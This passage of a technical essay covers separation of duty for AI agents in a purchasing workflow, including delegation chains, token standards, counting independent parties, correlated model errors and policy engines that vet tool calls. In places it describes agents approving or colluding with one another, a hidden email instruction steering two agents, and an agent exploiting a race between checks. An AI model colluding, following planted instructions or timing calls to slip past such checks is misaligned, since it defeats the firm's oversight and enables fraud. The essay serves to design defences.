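A firm could still build a Chinese wall from these parts. FIDES requires only that its labels form a lattice, which Sandhu's do. The firm could therefore use a list of companies as the confidentiality label and refuse any read that would raise a conversation's label to SYSHIGH. It would also need to keep a label for each accountable party after the conversation ends. Otherwise Ana could read about Bank A in one conversation and Bank B in the next, just as her agent could order PO-17 in one session and pay for it in another.

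## Delegation: how exclusion rules fail when authority is passed on

The rules so far mostly assume that an administrator gives each party its rights, but people also pass rights to one another. If Chen is ill and nobody else can pay for PO-17, the quickest solution is for Chen to let Ana use the payments role for a day. In *Detecting Conflicts in a Role-based Delegation Model*, Schaad argues from his study of a European bank that firms need this option because a formal request to an administrator is often too slow. Delegation is routine with agents, since Ana delegates whenever she gives an agent a task, and the agent delegates whenever it starts a helper.

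### Three models of role-based delegation

Barka and Sandhu, in *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions*, describe a basic model, RBDM0. Administrators assign a role's original members, and an original member can then make someone from another role a temporary member. A list of permitted role pairs determines which roles may delegate to which. For example, a professor may delegate to a secretary but not to a student. The recipient gets the whole role and can't pass it on.

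The giver sets a time limit, and any original member can end the delegation earlier, even if a colleague made it. This lets the firm stop a misbehaving recipient quickly, but the original members may overrule one another. Barka and Sandhu also consider letting only the giver end the delegation. That avoids such disputes, but the system must track who delegated what, and misconduct may continue longer.

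RDM2000, from Zhang, Ahn and Chu (2003), in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation*, allows several steps. Its policies have the form

$$can\_delegate(r, c, n)$$

where $r$ is a role, $c$ is a condition on the recipient's existing roles and $n$ is the maximum depth. With $can\_delegate(\text{Payments}, \text{Accounting}, 2)$, Chen may pass the payments role to somebody in Accounting, who may pass it on once more. Chen can also forbid the recipient from passing it on at all.

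Revocation in RDM2000 involves three choices, which give eight types:

- whether only the giver may revoke, or anyone earlier in the chain;
- whether the recipient also loses more senior roles that include the revoked one;
- whether the revocation cascades to everyone who received the role through that recipient.

In both models, users pass on whole roles, which may contain more permissions than the recipient needs. *PBDM* (Zhang, Oh and Sandhu, 2003) lets a user create a temporary "delegation role", put selected permissions or whole roles into it, and assign the recipient to it. In the basic version, a user can give a powerful permission to a junior colleague without any administrator noticing. A later version therefore lets administrators decide which permissions users may delegate, and another handles delegation from one role to another.

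| Model | What passes | How long | How deep | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBDM0 | A whole role | Until a time the giver sets | One step | Any original member |
| RDM2000 | A role or one junior to it | Until an optional time limit or revocation | Up to a set limit | The giver or, if policy allows, anyone earlier in the chain |
| PBDM | Permissions, roles or both | Until revocation (the formal model has no timer) | Up to a set limit | The giver and, in later versions, an administrator |

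PBDM leaves separation of duty to future work, but it lets users delegate individual permissions through new roles, which can bypass exclusions between existing roles. Suppose the Purchasing and Payments roles exclude each other, and Ana's agent has Purchasing. Chen creates a delegation role, D1, containing only the permission to authorise payments, and assigns Ana's agent to it. The agent can now order and pay, but D1 isn't on the exclusion list, so the check passes. This is Kuhn's leak again, and the remedy is still to exclude the permissions themselves, but now any employee who may delegate can cause the leak.

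### Whether the giver keeps the right

A delegation can be a grant, in which the giver keeps the right, or a transfer, in which the giver loses it. Barka and Sandhu's *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models* calls this distinction monotonicity and lists it among the ways delegation can vary. RBDM0, RDM2000 and PBDM all describe grants, since a delegation in these models adds a holder and removes none.

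Grants suit most work with agents, because Ana usually wants to keep placing orders while her agent does the same. A transfer doesn't increase the number of people who can order, but it can still defeat a static exclusion in the same way that reassigning roles does. If Ana authorises PO-17, transfers Purchasing to her agent and then receives Payments from Chen, she can pay for her own order, and her agent can place more.

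Transfers are also harder to enforce. If Ana has a senior role that includes Purchasing, taking Purchasing away from her changes nothing, because she still inherits its permissions through the senior role. A conflict can arise when the transfer ends, too. If Purchasing returns to Ana automatically after a week and she has gained Payments in the meantime, she will hold two roles that exclude each other. The system has to treat the return as a new assignment and check the exclusions again.

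### Schaad's conflict

In Schaad's first and simplest case, roles $r_1$ and $r_2$ exclude each other. A colleague delegates $r_2$ to a user who already has $r_1$, so the user now has both.

His longer example is a department that issues cheques. An accountant prepares each cheque, a supervisor signs it and a clerk dispatches it. The accountant's role excludes both of the others. Andreas is the supervisor. Jonathan is both an accountant and a clerk, an exception the department allows because it is short of staff.

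Jonathan can prepare and dispatch a cheque but can't sign one until Andreas delegates the supervisor role to him. He then has all three permissions and can issue a cheque alone. Schaad wrote the roles and rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the program reported the violation as soon as he added the delegation.

The program's delegation rule tests only whether Andreas is an original supervisor and whether Jonathan lacks the role. It allows the delegation, and a separate query then finds the conflict. Schaad concludes that a system must check for conflicts at every delegation, since administrators can't anticipate them when they set up the roles. RDM2000 can do this with an "integrity rule" that blocks a delegation if the recipient already has a conflicting role.

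Blocking every such delegation may leave nobody to cover for Andreas, so Schaad lists other remedies. One is to suspend Jonathan's original roles while he acts as supervisor. He then never has all the permissions at once, but he could still sign a cheque that he prepared the day before. Schaad also suggests restricting delegation according to what the recipient has already done, which would prevent this.

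Schaad also proposes separating a person's function from their position. Andreas, a Group Manager, could then delegate the supervisor function only to another Group Manager, not to Jonathan, who is a Team Manager. But Andreas is the only Group Manager in Schaad's example, so cheques would go unsigned until he returned.

### Two agents, one origin

Each of these checks covers the roles of one recipient. Suppose the firm uses a dynamic exclusion, and Ana has both the Purchasing and Payments roles. She delegates Purchasing to one agent and Payments to another. Each agent has its own identity, as Microsoft advises.

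The ordering agent authorises PO-17 and the payment agent pays for it, both on Ana's behalf. Each agent has one role, so neither violates a static exclusion. Each session has one active role, so the dynamic rule holds too. RDM2000's integrity rule would allow both delegations, because neither recipient had a conflicting role. Even a record of past actions doesn't reveal the conflict if it contains only the agents' names, because the names are different.

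A system can catch some violations by tracing each agent's authority back to its origin and comparing the origins. This works when Ana delegates ordering and payment to separate agents, because both chains start with her. It fails if Chen lends Ana the payments role and she passes it to her payment agent. The order then originates with Ana and the payment with Chen, although Ana directed both agents. The check also fails if Ana delegates ordering and Ben delegates payment to the same agent, because the origins differ but one agent carries out both steps.

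| What the check compares | Ana delegates both roles | Ana delegates one role and borrows the other from Chen | Ana and Ben use the same agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last identity | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| The origin | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Every party in the chain | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Each request should therefore carry its whole delegation chain, and the exclusion should apply to every party in that chain, including the origin. This catches parties that appear in both chains, but it can't determine whether two chains with no party in common are independent.

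### The check on a three-link chain

In the code below, each link records a giver, a receiver and the rights passed between them. Each order's record stores the full chain behind every step.

```
parties(chain):
    return {chain[0].giver} and every link.receiver in chain

decide(requester, chain, step, object):
    if chain is empty:
        return DENY
    holder = chain[0].giver
    rights = original_rights(holder)
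    for each link in chain:
        if link.giver != holder or not genuine(link):
            return DENY
        if expired(link) or revoked(link):
            return DENY
        if link.rights is not contained in rights:
            return DENY
        holder = link.receiver
        rights = link.rights
    if holder != requester or (step, object) not in rights:
        return DENY
    for each entry in record[object]:
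        if conflicts(entry.step, step):
            if parties(entry.chain) overlaps parties(chain):
                return DENY
    return PERMIT
```

Suppose a helper asks to pay for PO-17 and PO-18 with this chain:

| Link | Giver | Receiver | Rights passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chen | Ana | Record invoices and authorise payments on all orders |
| 2 | Ana | Payment agent | Authorise payments on all orders |
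| 3 | Payment agent | Helper | Authorise payments on PO-17 and PO-18 |

The parties to the delegation chain are Chen, Ana, the payment agent and the helper. The links connect, and each passes on no more authority than the one before it.

The six-line log from the discussion of history constraints shows that Ana's agent authorised PO-17, so the chain for that entry contains Ana. Because the two sets overlap, the system refuses the payment, whereas a check on the helper's name alone would have found no conflict.

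The system also refuses the payment for PO-18. Ben's agent authorised the order, which causes no overlap, but Chen's agent recorded the delivery, and the payment authority originates with Chen. The earlier rule let Ana pay for PO-18 when the payments role was her own.

The refusal is defensible, since Chen confirmed the delivery and also chose who could pay for it. But Chen may simply have been ill, with no interest in PO-18. The stricter rule can also leave too few people to do the work. If Ana pays using authority from Chen, both are ruled out for the order and the delivery, so a firm of three has only Ben left for two steps that need different people. An administrator could assign Ana the payments role directly for the day, after checking that the request isn't a way to hide Chen's involvement. The chain would then start with Ana, and PO-18 could go ahead.

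This works because the chain starts with an original member of the role and leaves out the administrator who assigned the role. If it included the administrator, a single administrator might appear in every chain and block every order. A coordinating agent that passes on everybody's requests has the same effect. The firm can exempt software that forwards requests unchanged, but exempting an agent that decides what to forward would hide a party with influence over the purchase.

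### What the check depends on

If the payment agent could leave out the link from Chen to Ana, the delegation chain would no longer show where the agent's authority came from. Each delegator should sign its link together with a reference to the previous one, so that removing a link breaks the chain. The payment service must also refuse requests without a chain. If the payment agent has the payments role in its own name, it can start a new chain that doesn't mention Ana, so the role assignment needs to count as Ana's.

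Each link may pass on all of the giver's rights or narrow them to a subset, but it may never add rights. In RDM2000, a user can narrow a delegation by passing on a junior role, and in PBDM by choosing individual permissions. Rights delegated to agents usually need to be limited to particular objects too, as in link 3. Narrowing reduces the damage if an attacker steers the helper, but it doesn't replace the exclusion check, because even a right to pay only for PO-17 is enough to complete Ana's fraud.

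**Revocation that reaches descendants.** If Chen withdraws the payments role from Ana, the payment agent and its helper should lose it too. An agent that starts five helpers, each of which starts five more, and so on for three levels, has 155 descendants:

$$5 + 25 + 125 = 155$$

RDM2000 offers two ways to carry out a cascading revocation. The "eager" method removes every descendant at once, which is difficult in a distributed system. The "lazy" method marks only Ana's link as revoked and checks the whole chain when a descendant next activates the role.

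The lazy method takes much less work, but it isn't strict enough for an agent that keeps a session open for hours. RDM2000's rule for ordinary access tests only whether the role is active and contains the permission, so the payment agent could keep making payments in a session it opened before the revocation. The code above checks every link at every action, which agrees with Microsoft's advice that each service should recheck roles and scope on every call and not rely on the coordinating agent to have done so.

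A non-cascading revocation can erase the record of who delegated a role. In RDM2000, if a director removes a project leader but leaves her staff's roles in place, the director may replace her as the giver of those roles. If Chen removes Ana in this way, the chain runs directly from Chen to the payment agent. The agent can then pay for the order Ana authorised, even though she set up the agent and may have left instructions in its memory. The system should therefore keep former links for the exclusion check even after they stop conferring rights.

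### What current mechanisms carry

OAuth is the usual way to let a program act in an online service without its user's password. A 2020 extension, OAuth token exchange, lets a program trade one token for another as a request moves between services. The new token can identify both the party the request is made for (the subject) and the program now acting (in an actor claim). Actor claims can be nested, so a token could list Ana as the subject, the helper as the current actor and the payment agent inside the helper's claim.

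This format can hold the whole chain, but under the standard, a service deciding on access must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are for information only. A service can therefore compare origins and detect Ana's two agents, but if Chen is the subject and Ana is an earlier actor, including Ana in the comparison would go beyond the standard.

The token's issuer can also leave out the actor claim, which makes the request look as if it came directly from the subject. The token then records where the request originated but not which agents handled it. If an agent instead requests a token purely in its own name, the token doesn't record the origin.

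In token exchange, the issuer decides whether the new token has narrower rights than the old one, and revoking the old token doesn't necessarily invalidate tokens already issued from it. A firm has to require narrower rights itself. It also has to either revoke the derived tokens along with the original or use tokens that expire so quickly that late revocation matters little.

In 2025, South and others proposed a scheme for authenticated delegation that builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token ties the two together and limits what the agent may do. This preserves the origin of the authority when Ana delegates directly to her agent. To preserve it along the helper's chain, each further delegation token would also have to refer to the one before it.

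SAGA, an architecture from 2025, focuses on which agents may contact one another. Users register their agents with a central provider and set contact policies, and the agents communicate using limited tokens. Because the provider has a record of who registered each agent, it could confirm that the ordering agent and the payment agent both belong to Ana. But a token for contact between two agents doesn't record the history of the task. If Ana's agent asks Ben's agent to arrange a payment, and Ben's agent contacts a third agent, the token for that last contact points to Ben rather than Ana.

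The IETF, which maintains OAuth, is still working on standards for this problem. Its short-lived transaction tokens are meant to carry the original user and the details of a request between services within one trusted domain. This suits an origin check inside the firm. The whole-chain check would also need the token to list every intermediate agent, and a supplier or payment provider outside the domain would need another way to receive the chain.

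Logs can fill some of the gaps afterwards. Microsoft recommends recording the agent, its role, the user it acts for and an identifier that links related calls across systems. An auditor could use these records to reconstruct how Chen's authority reached the helper, but only after the money had gone.

A firm that runs its own token service can apply the check earlier without changing OAuth. The service would compare the whole chain with the record for PO-17 before issuing a payment token, which would be valid only for that payment and only for about a minute. The purchasing system could then rely on the top-level claims, as the standard requires. The token service would need access to the order's history, and the purchasing system would have to reject payment tokens issued elsewhere.

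## Which agents count as separate parties

The whole-chain check catches Ana when her name appears behind two conflicting steps, but it can't establish that two different names belong to two independent parties. Every model so far relies on two assumptions about this. Sandhu states that each person has exactly one user identity, and Clark and Wilson state that the people who share a task do not collude.

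### Why the assumptions worked for employees

Sandhu admitted that a computer can't enforce his assumption, which depends on administrative controls outside the system, and that many systems of the time violated it. Those controls still worked tolerably well for employees. To act as two people, Ana would have needed a second personnel file and a second salary for an invented colleague nobody had met. A platform can create another agent identity in seconds without any of that. If each identity counts as a party, Ana can supply as many parties as PO-17 needs.

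*AuthorityLens* (2026) measures the difference between adding parties and separating them. An agent gets full credit for an outcome it can bring about alone, and half credit if it also needs one other party. OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 1.000 with full access and 0.764 when some outcomes needed the user's agreement. Starting any number of child agents left both scores unchanged, because each child only added another party that could act without the others.

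It was reasonable to assume that employees would not collude, because colluding is risky. An employee has to approach a colleague, who may refuse, report them or demand a share, and both could lose their jobs. An agent has no job to lose and risks almost nothing by asking another agent for an approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that where agents can approve one another, separation degenerates into self-approval. Investigators have also found agents coordinating without being told to.

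Two agents can produce the effect of a conspiracy without communicating. If both read an email with a hidden instruction, both may follow it, and the firm then loses as much money as if they had colluded.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) separates the agents that propose actions from the components that judge them, and it explicitly assumes non-collusion. A firm that uses this design has to make that assumption true, and a list of agent names is not enough to do so.

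### Counting classes instead of identities

A firm can group identities into classes and require conflicting steps to come from different classes. Let $c(p)$ be the class of identity $p$. For every pair of conflicting steps $s$ and $s'$, a plan $\pi$ must satisfy

$$c(\pi(s)) \ne c(\pi(s'))$$

and the headcount for a task becomes

$$|\{c(p) : p \in D\}| \ge k$$

If every identity has its own class, this is the ordinary rule. Merging classes can only make the rule stricter.

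How agents are grouped into parties matters a great deal. Suppose Ana's ordering agent authorises PO-17, and either of two agents could pay for it. Ana's payment agent uses a model from a different company than the ordering agent's but reads the same supplier email. Ben's payment agent uses the same model as the ordering agent but reads a warehouse scan instead. The firm's automation team runs all three agents.

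| Classes by | Ana's payment agent | Ben's payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Permit | Permit |
| Responsible human | Deny | Permit |
| Operator | Deny | Deny |
| Underlying model | Permit | Deny |
| Shared inputs | Deny | Permit |

**Agent identity** is the easiest grouping to implement. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for governing the documents that agents rely on, requires each version's author and publisher to be different principals. This requirement works only if each principal belongs to a different person.

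GitHub, the code-hosting service, treats its coding agent and the human responsible for it as one party. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot for a change may approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve it too.

**Operator** means whoever runs the agents and can change their instructions. Under this grouping, no two agents in a firm with a single platform count as separate parties, so it is too strict for ordinary steps. It is better suited to the record of the agents' work. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) puts the agents that do the work under one executive and the evidence about them under another, because evidence is weaker when the same trust domain produces and assesses it. Small teams can approximate this with separate keys or an outside auditor.

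**Shared inputs** depend on what each agent read for a given order, so they don't form fixed classes. They can also overlap, as when agent 1 shares an email with agent 2, and agent 2 shares a scan with agent 3, but agents 1 and 3 share nothing. Merging everything that overlaps would soon put all the firm's agents in one class. Recording the outside sources behind each step, and comparing the lists for the two steps when an agent attempts the second, works better.

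A firm has to decide which kind of independence each step needs. If it required two agents to differ under all five groupings, both candidates for PO-17 would fail, and a small firm would soon run out of eligible parties. Grouping by model, for instance, makes sense only if agents with the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two reviewers who miss the same error

Suppose an order contains an error, and each of two reviewers misses it with probability $p$. If their misses have correlation $r$, the probability that both miss it is

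$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is the covariance of their misses. With $p = 0.05$:

| Correlation $r$ | Both miss | Out of 10,000 faulty orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.5 | about 2.6% | about 260 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

At $r = 0.5$, once the first reviewer has missed an error, the second misses it with probability $p + r(1-p)$, or 52.5 per cent. Both reviewers therefore miss about 2.6 per cent of faulty orders, about ten times as many as two independent reviewers would. A single reviewer with that miss rate would protect the firm equally well.

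### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company, so choosing the two best models may be a poor way to get independence.

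*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option even more often, 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

These percentages describe cases in which the models have already failed, so they can't serve as $r$ in the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something closer. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 items, and the majority view of 100 human annotators set the right answer for each. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective independent votes:

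$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies, so two models coming from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent.

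With $r = 0.39$, the earlier formula gives a joint miss rate of 2.1 per cent. This is only an illustration, because judging sentences isn't much like checking invoices, and people disagreed about many of the items. Even on items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the panel did little better, with 2.7 effective votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on similar tasks. That estimate may be somewhat too high, because Kohli drew labels at random from the pooled answers rather than following individual annotators.

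Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. He gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. The figure for models probably overstates their shared flaws, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because their forecasts would be compared with the same outcomes.

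Mistakes are easier to define in programs, since a test can show whether the output is right. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, then combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five that mixed models achieved 0.44 of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups from a single model achieved 0.24. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, where a second opinion often matters most.

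Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. None of the prompts tested assigned a role, but the result should worry a firm that runs the same model first as "clerk" and then as "auditor".

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers wrote the same missile-launch program and often failed on the same inputs. Coding agents wrote 48 programs that passed an initial screen, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs, across different agents and programming languages, confused the circle through three points with the smallest circle that encloses them.

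Voting still reduced the mean number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Correlated reviewers are therefore worth having, as long as the firm doesn't multiply their error rates as if they were independent. Many of the models in these studies are now old, but the finding that accurate models share more errors gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

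### Who should count for fraud, and who for error

The strictest position is that only humans count as separate parties. Each person has one identity if the personnel office keeps accurate records, and people can refuse and bear the consequences. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, reserves some approvals for humans and never lets an agent grant rights to itself. It also shows that splitting work between agents can be useful even if they don't count as separate parties. One agent builds a program and another runs it, so neither has the rights to do both, even if they share a model.

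But people's attention is limited, so Ben may miss more errors on his 400th approval of the day than a model would. He and Ana may also ask the same model for advice, which would give them a shared source of error. Spiro looked for signs of models influencing people's judgments by tracking human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. He found no significant shift towards the models' forecasts beyond the general movement towards the truth. However, the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were less accurate than they were.

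Under a more flexible position, agents with different models count as separate reviewers for error but not for fraud. This seems roughly right. A second reviewer with $p = 0.05$ and $r = 0.39$ would cut missed errors from 5 per cent to 2.1 per cent, a worthwhile improvement. But those averages assume that errors arrive by chance, whereas an attacker can look for an email that fools both models. Ana doesn't need to fool her own agents, because she can instruct them. Her payment agent may therefore check an invoice for misread amounts, but it still counts as Ana when somebody has to authorise the payment.

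In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), GitHub announced an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires. A firm that turns this on should find out what happens when Copilot also wrote the change, because grouping agents by model would put the author and the reviewer in one class.

A deterministic checker, such as the program that compares PO-17's invoice with the order and the delivery, is a better candidate for a separate party than a second model, because persuasive wording in an email can't change the checker's rules. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly sends a panel of models' approvals of factual claims to a check against evidence if the models seem likely to miss the same falsehoods.

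A checker's errors aren't necessarily independent either. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether programs were correct and compared their errors with those of a partial test suite. On one benchmark, the correlation between the tests' errors and the models' errors was −0.04, well below the 0.26 among the models. On another set it was 0.31, slightly above the models' 0.28. Hard programs can lead both a limited set of tests and a panel of models to make errors.

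Shu also found that replacing one model's vote with the test result could change the outcome only when the panel had split 4–3, which happened about 16 per cent of the time in the main experiment. Separation of duty gives a checker more influence, because each required party can stop the order alone, so the checker can block a bad payment even if every model has approved it.

The firm still has to assign the checker to a class. If Ana can edit its rules, or if it only compares records that her agents wrote, it belongs in Ana's class. In the AAM/5C model, someone would have to compromise two distinct human identities to change the rules, and the guarantee also depends on uncompromised components attesting to the inputs. Under similar conditions, a checker could act as the second party for the payment on PO-17 if the evidence of delivery comes from a warehouse scan that Ana can't alter.

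## Policy engines that decide each tool call

Checking an order's history, a delegation chain or the class of a party requires a program that intercepts each tool call and permits or denies it. Such a program is a policy engine, a modern form of the reference monitor. It can't enforce every rule a firm might want, and security researchers worked out the limits long before agents existed.

### What a monitor can enforce

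Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it just before a step that would break the policy. Such a mechanism has only the steps taken so far and the one about to happen. It can't use later steps, or what the program would have done with different data. Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A policy is a safety property if a monitor can judge each run by itself, and if every run that breaks the policy does so at a definite point, after which no continuation can put things right. Let $P$ be the set of runs that the policy allows, $\sigma$ a run and $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ steps. Then

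$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_i\tau \notin P \text{ for every continuation } \tau$$

Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second it blocks every message. ClawLess's rule about outbound connections has the same form.

When a policy engine refuses an agent's call, it usually lets the agent carry on. Schneider found that letting a monitor do this instead of halting the program doesn't change which policies it can enforce. Monitors that can also hold back actions and insert new ones can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties, but an engine that can only allow or refuse each call can't.

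The rule about conflicting steps on one order is a safety property. If Ana authorised PO-17 and then pays for it, the payment breaks the rule, and no later event can undo the violation. Limits on active roles are also safety properties, because a session violates them when it activates the second role.

Secrecy behind a Chinese wall isn't a safety property, because a single run can't show whether it was violated. Ana's report reveals Bank A's plans if the report would have been different had the plans been different. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on writing to any other client's file after reading Bank A's. That ban is a safety property, but it also blocks harmless reports. A label tracker that never misses an information flow must therefore raise some false alarms.

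A monitor also cannot guarantee that PO-17 will eventually be paid, because an unpaid order can always be paid later, so there is no point at which payment has definitely failed. The look-ahead test enforces a weaker requirement, that every permitted step must leave the order with a valid plan. This test needs more than the record of past steps.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refined the result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. An engine can enforce a rule that nobody may pay a supplier within a day of a change to its bank details, because it can refuse the payment, but it can't enforce a rule that the firm must pay within 30 days, because it can't stop the deadline from passing. Most monitors can also observe role assignments but not prevent them. If an administrator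 takes the payments role from Chen, the only person who can pay for PO-17, an engine that handles only tool calls can't ensure that the order can still be completed. For the same reason, static separation of duty should be enforced in the software that assigns roles.

### One tool call from proposal to record

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an agent harness built on the principle that the model proposes an action and the host program authorises, executes and records it. For a payment on PO-17, the path could look like this:

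1. The model writes a call to `authorise_payment` with the order number PO-17. At this stage the call is only text.
2. The harness builds the complete request, including the amount and the recipient, and freezes it.
3. The harness adds the agent's identity and delegation chain, which it takes from verified credentials, and the history of PO-17, which it takes from the record.
4. The engine applies its rules and returns "permit" or "deny", preferably with a reason.
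5. If the answer is "permit", the harness executes the frozen request.
6. The harness records the request, the decision and the outcome.

The freezing comes from Silverlock's design for Cloudflare. Without it, the agent could get permission to pay \$900 and then send a request for \$9,000. (Single-use approvals rely on the same idea.)

The model supplies only the operation and its arguments. If it could also supply the identity or the history, an attacker could supply them too, through text the model reads. In Silverlock's design, each log entry includes the task, the person who started it, the agent now acting, the operation, the resource, the decision and the outcome. The log should include denials, because a series of refused payments may be the first sign that someone has steered an agent.

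This path ensures that some rule applies to every call that goes through the harness, but the rule may be wrong. Jin and colleagues state that Agentao gives no formal safety guarantees.

### The PO-17 rule in a general policy language

In standard access-control architectures, the policy decision point is the component that returns "permit" or "deny". Two widely used engines for this role are Cedar, Amazon's policy language and engine, and Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine with rules written in a language called Rego. Both compute a decision from the request and whatever data the surrounding system supplies. Neither takes its own earlier decisions into account, so neither can detect that Ana ordered the goods unless the system supplies the history of PO-17.

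In *Subjects, Not Authors*, which covers data sharing between companies, Lee and Lee (2026) warn that a stateless evaluator can't detect a forbidden outcome that an agent assembles from permitted steps. They think this is probably the most important threat they list.

The rule for paying an order might look like this in Rego:

```
package purchasing

default pay := false

pay if {
    "authorise_payment" in input.rights
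    count(input.parties) > 0
    "authorise_order" in done
    "record_delivery" in done
    "record_invoice" in done
    not conflict
}

done contains entry.step if {
    some entry in input.history
    entry.object == input.object
}

conflict if {
    some entry in input.history
    entry.object == input.object
    entry.step in {"authorise_order", "record_delivery"}
    some party in entry.parties
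    party in input.parties
}
```

Here `input.parties` contains everyone in the requester's delegation chain, and each entry in the history lists the parties behind that step. The rule produces the same results as before on the six-line log. When Ana's agent asks to pay for PO-17, `conflict` is true and the engine denies the payment. For PO-18, `conflict` is false and the engine permits the payment.

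In Rego, `not conflict` succeeds whenever the engine can't show that `conflict` is true, so it would also succeed if the harness failed to send the history. The three `done` lines guard against this by requiring evidence of the earlier steps, and the `count` line guards against a missing delegation chain. These lines don't catch a history entry that lists no parties. Such an entry can never cause a conflict, so the service that writes the history has to reject incomplete entries.

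Cedar has no loops, so the harness would have to collect the parties behind the conflicting steps into a set, and Cedar would check whether that set overlaps with the requester's chain. Cedar also ignores any rule that produces an error. If the check is in a separate "forbid" rule and the set is missing, Cedar ignores that rule and an ordinary "permit" rule lets the payment through. It is safer to have the "permit" rule itself require no overlap, because it then fails if the set is missing.

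The purchase history also has to be current. Open Policy Agent can hold a copy of outside data in memory, which suits lists of roles that change once a day. A copy of the purchase history that is ten seconds old is much less useful, because an agent may have taken several steps since then.

### When two calls arrive together

Even an up-to-date history can fail to prevent a violation if two calls arrive at almost the same time. Suppose Ana's payment agent asks to pay for PO-18 while her ordering agent asks to authorise an amendment that raises the price. Authorising an amendment counts as authorising the order, so Ana may do either but not both.

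| Time | Ordering agent's call | Payment agent's call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The engine reads the history and finds no conflict | |
| 10 ms | | The engine reads the history and finds no conflict |
| 20 ms | The engine permits the amendment | |
| 30 ms | | The engine permits the payment |
| 50 ms | The harness records the amendment | |
| 60 ms | | The harness records the payment |

Both decisions were correct for the history the engine had read, and together they break the rule.

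Clerks rarely cause this problem. Suppose the gap between reading the history and recording the action is $w$ and two calls start at random moments within a period $T$. The probability that they overlap is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{w}{T}\right)^2$$

With $w$ = 50 milliseconds and two clerks acting at random times in an eight-hour day, the chance is about 1 in 288,000. If one instruction makes two agents act within the same second, it is almost 10 per cent. An agent that learned about the gap could also send the calls together on purpose.

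The cure is to check and record in one atomic step, meaning that no other call on the same order can come between the two. Schneider's monitor already works this way, since it permits a step and updates its state together. Silverlock suggests either a single program that handles all updates in turn or a "compare-and-set" operation. For the latter, each order's history has a version number:

```
repeat:
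    entries, version = read_history(object)
    if engine(request, entries) == DENY:
        return DENY
    if append_if_version_is(object, version, request, "reserved"):
        break
run the frozen request
mark the entry "done" or "failed"
```

If both calls read version 7, the first to write changes it to version 8. The second write fails because version 7 is no longer current, so the engine checks the second call against the new history and denies it. Calls on other orders don't have to wait. If several orders share one history because they came from the same purchase request, the version number has to be kept for the request rather than for each order.

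The entry starts as "reserved" because the harness has to write it before the payment runs. A reservation should count against Ana when the engine checks for conflicts, but not when it checks whether a step is complete, so the Rego rule would need to handle the two checks differently. If the payment fails, the harness marks the entry as failed and the rule ignores it. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the money moved, the reservation should stand until someone finds out.

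Reads need the same treatment when a Chinese wall applies. In Silverlock's design, the harness withholds a protected document from the model until every component that enforces the policy has confirmed the new restrictions.

All of this happens outside Cedar and Open Policy Agent, which only decide whether to allow each tool call. A firm that installs either still has to build or buy the history and the atomic write.

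### What engines for agents remember

Researchers have built several policy engines for AI agents. They differ mainly in what they store between calls, which determines whether they can require two calls to come from different parties.

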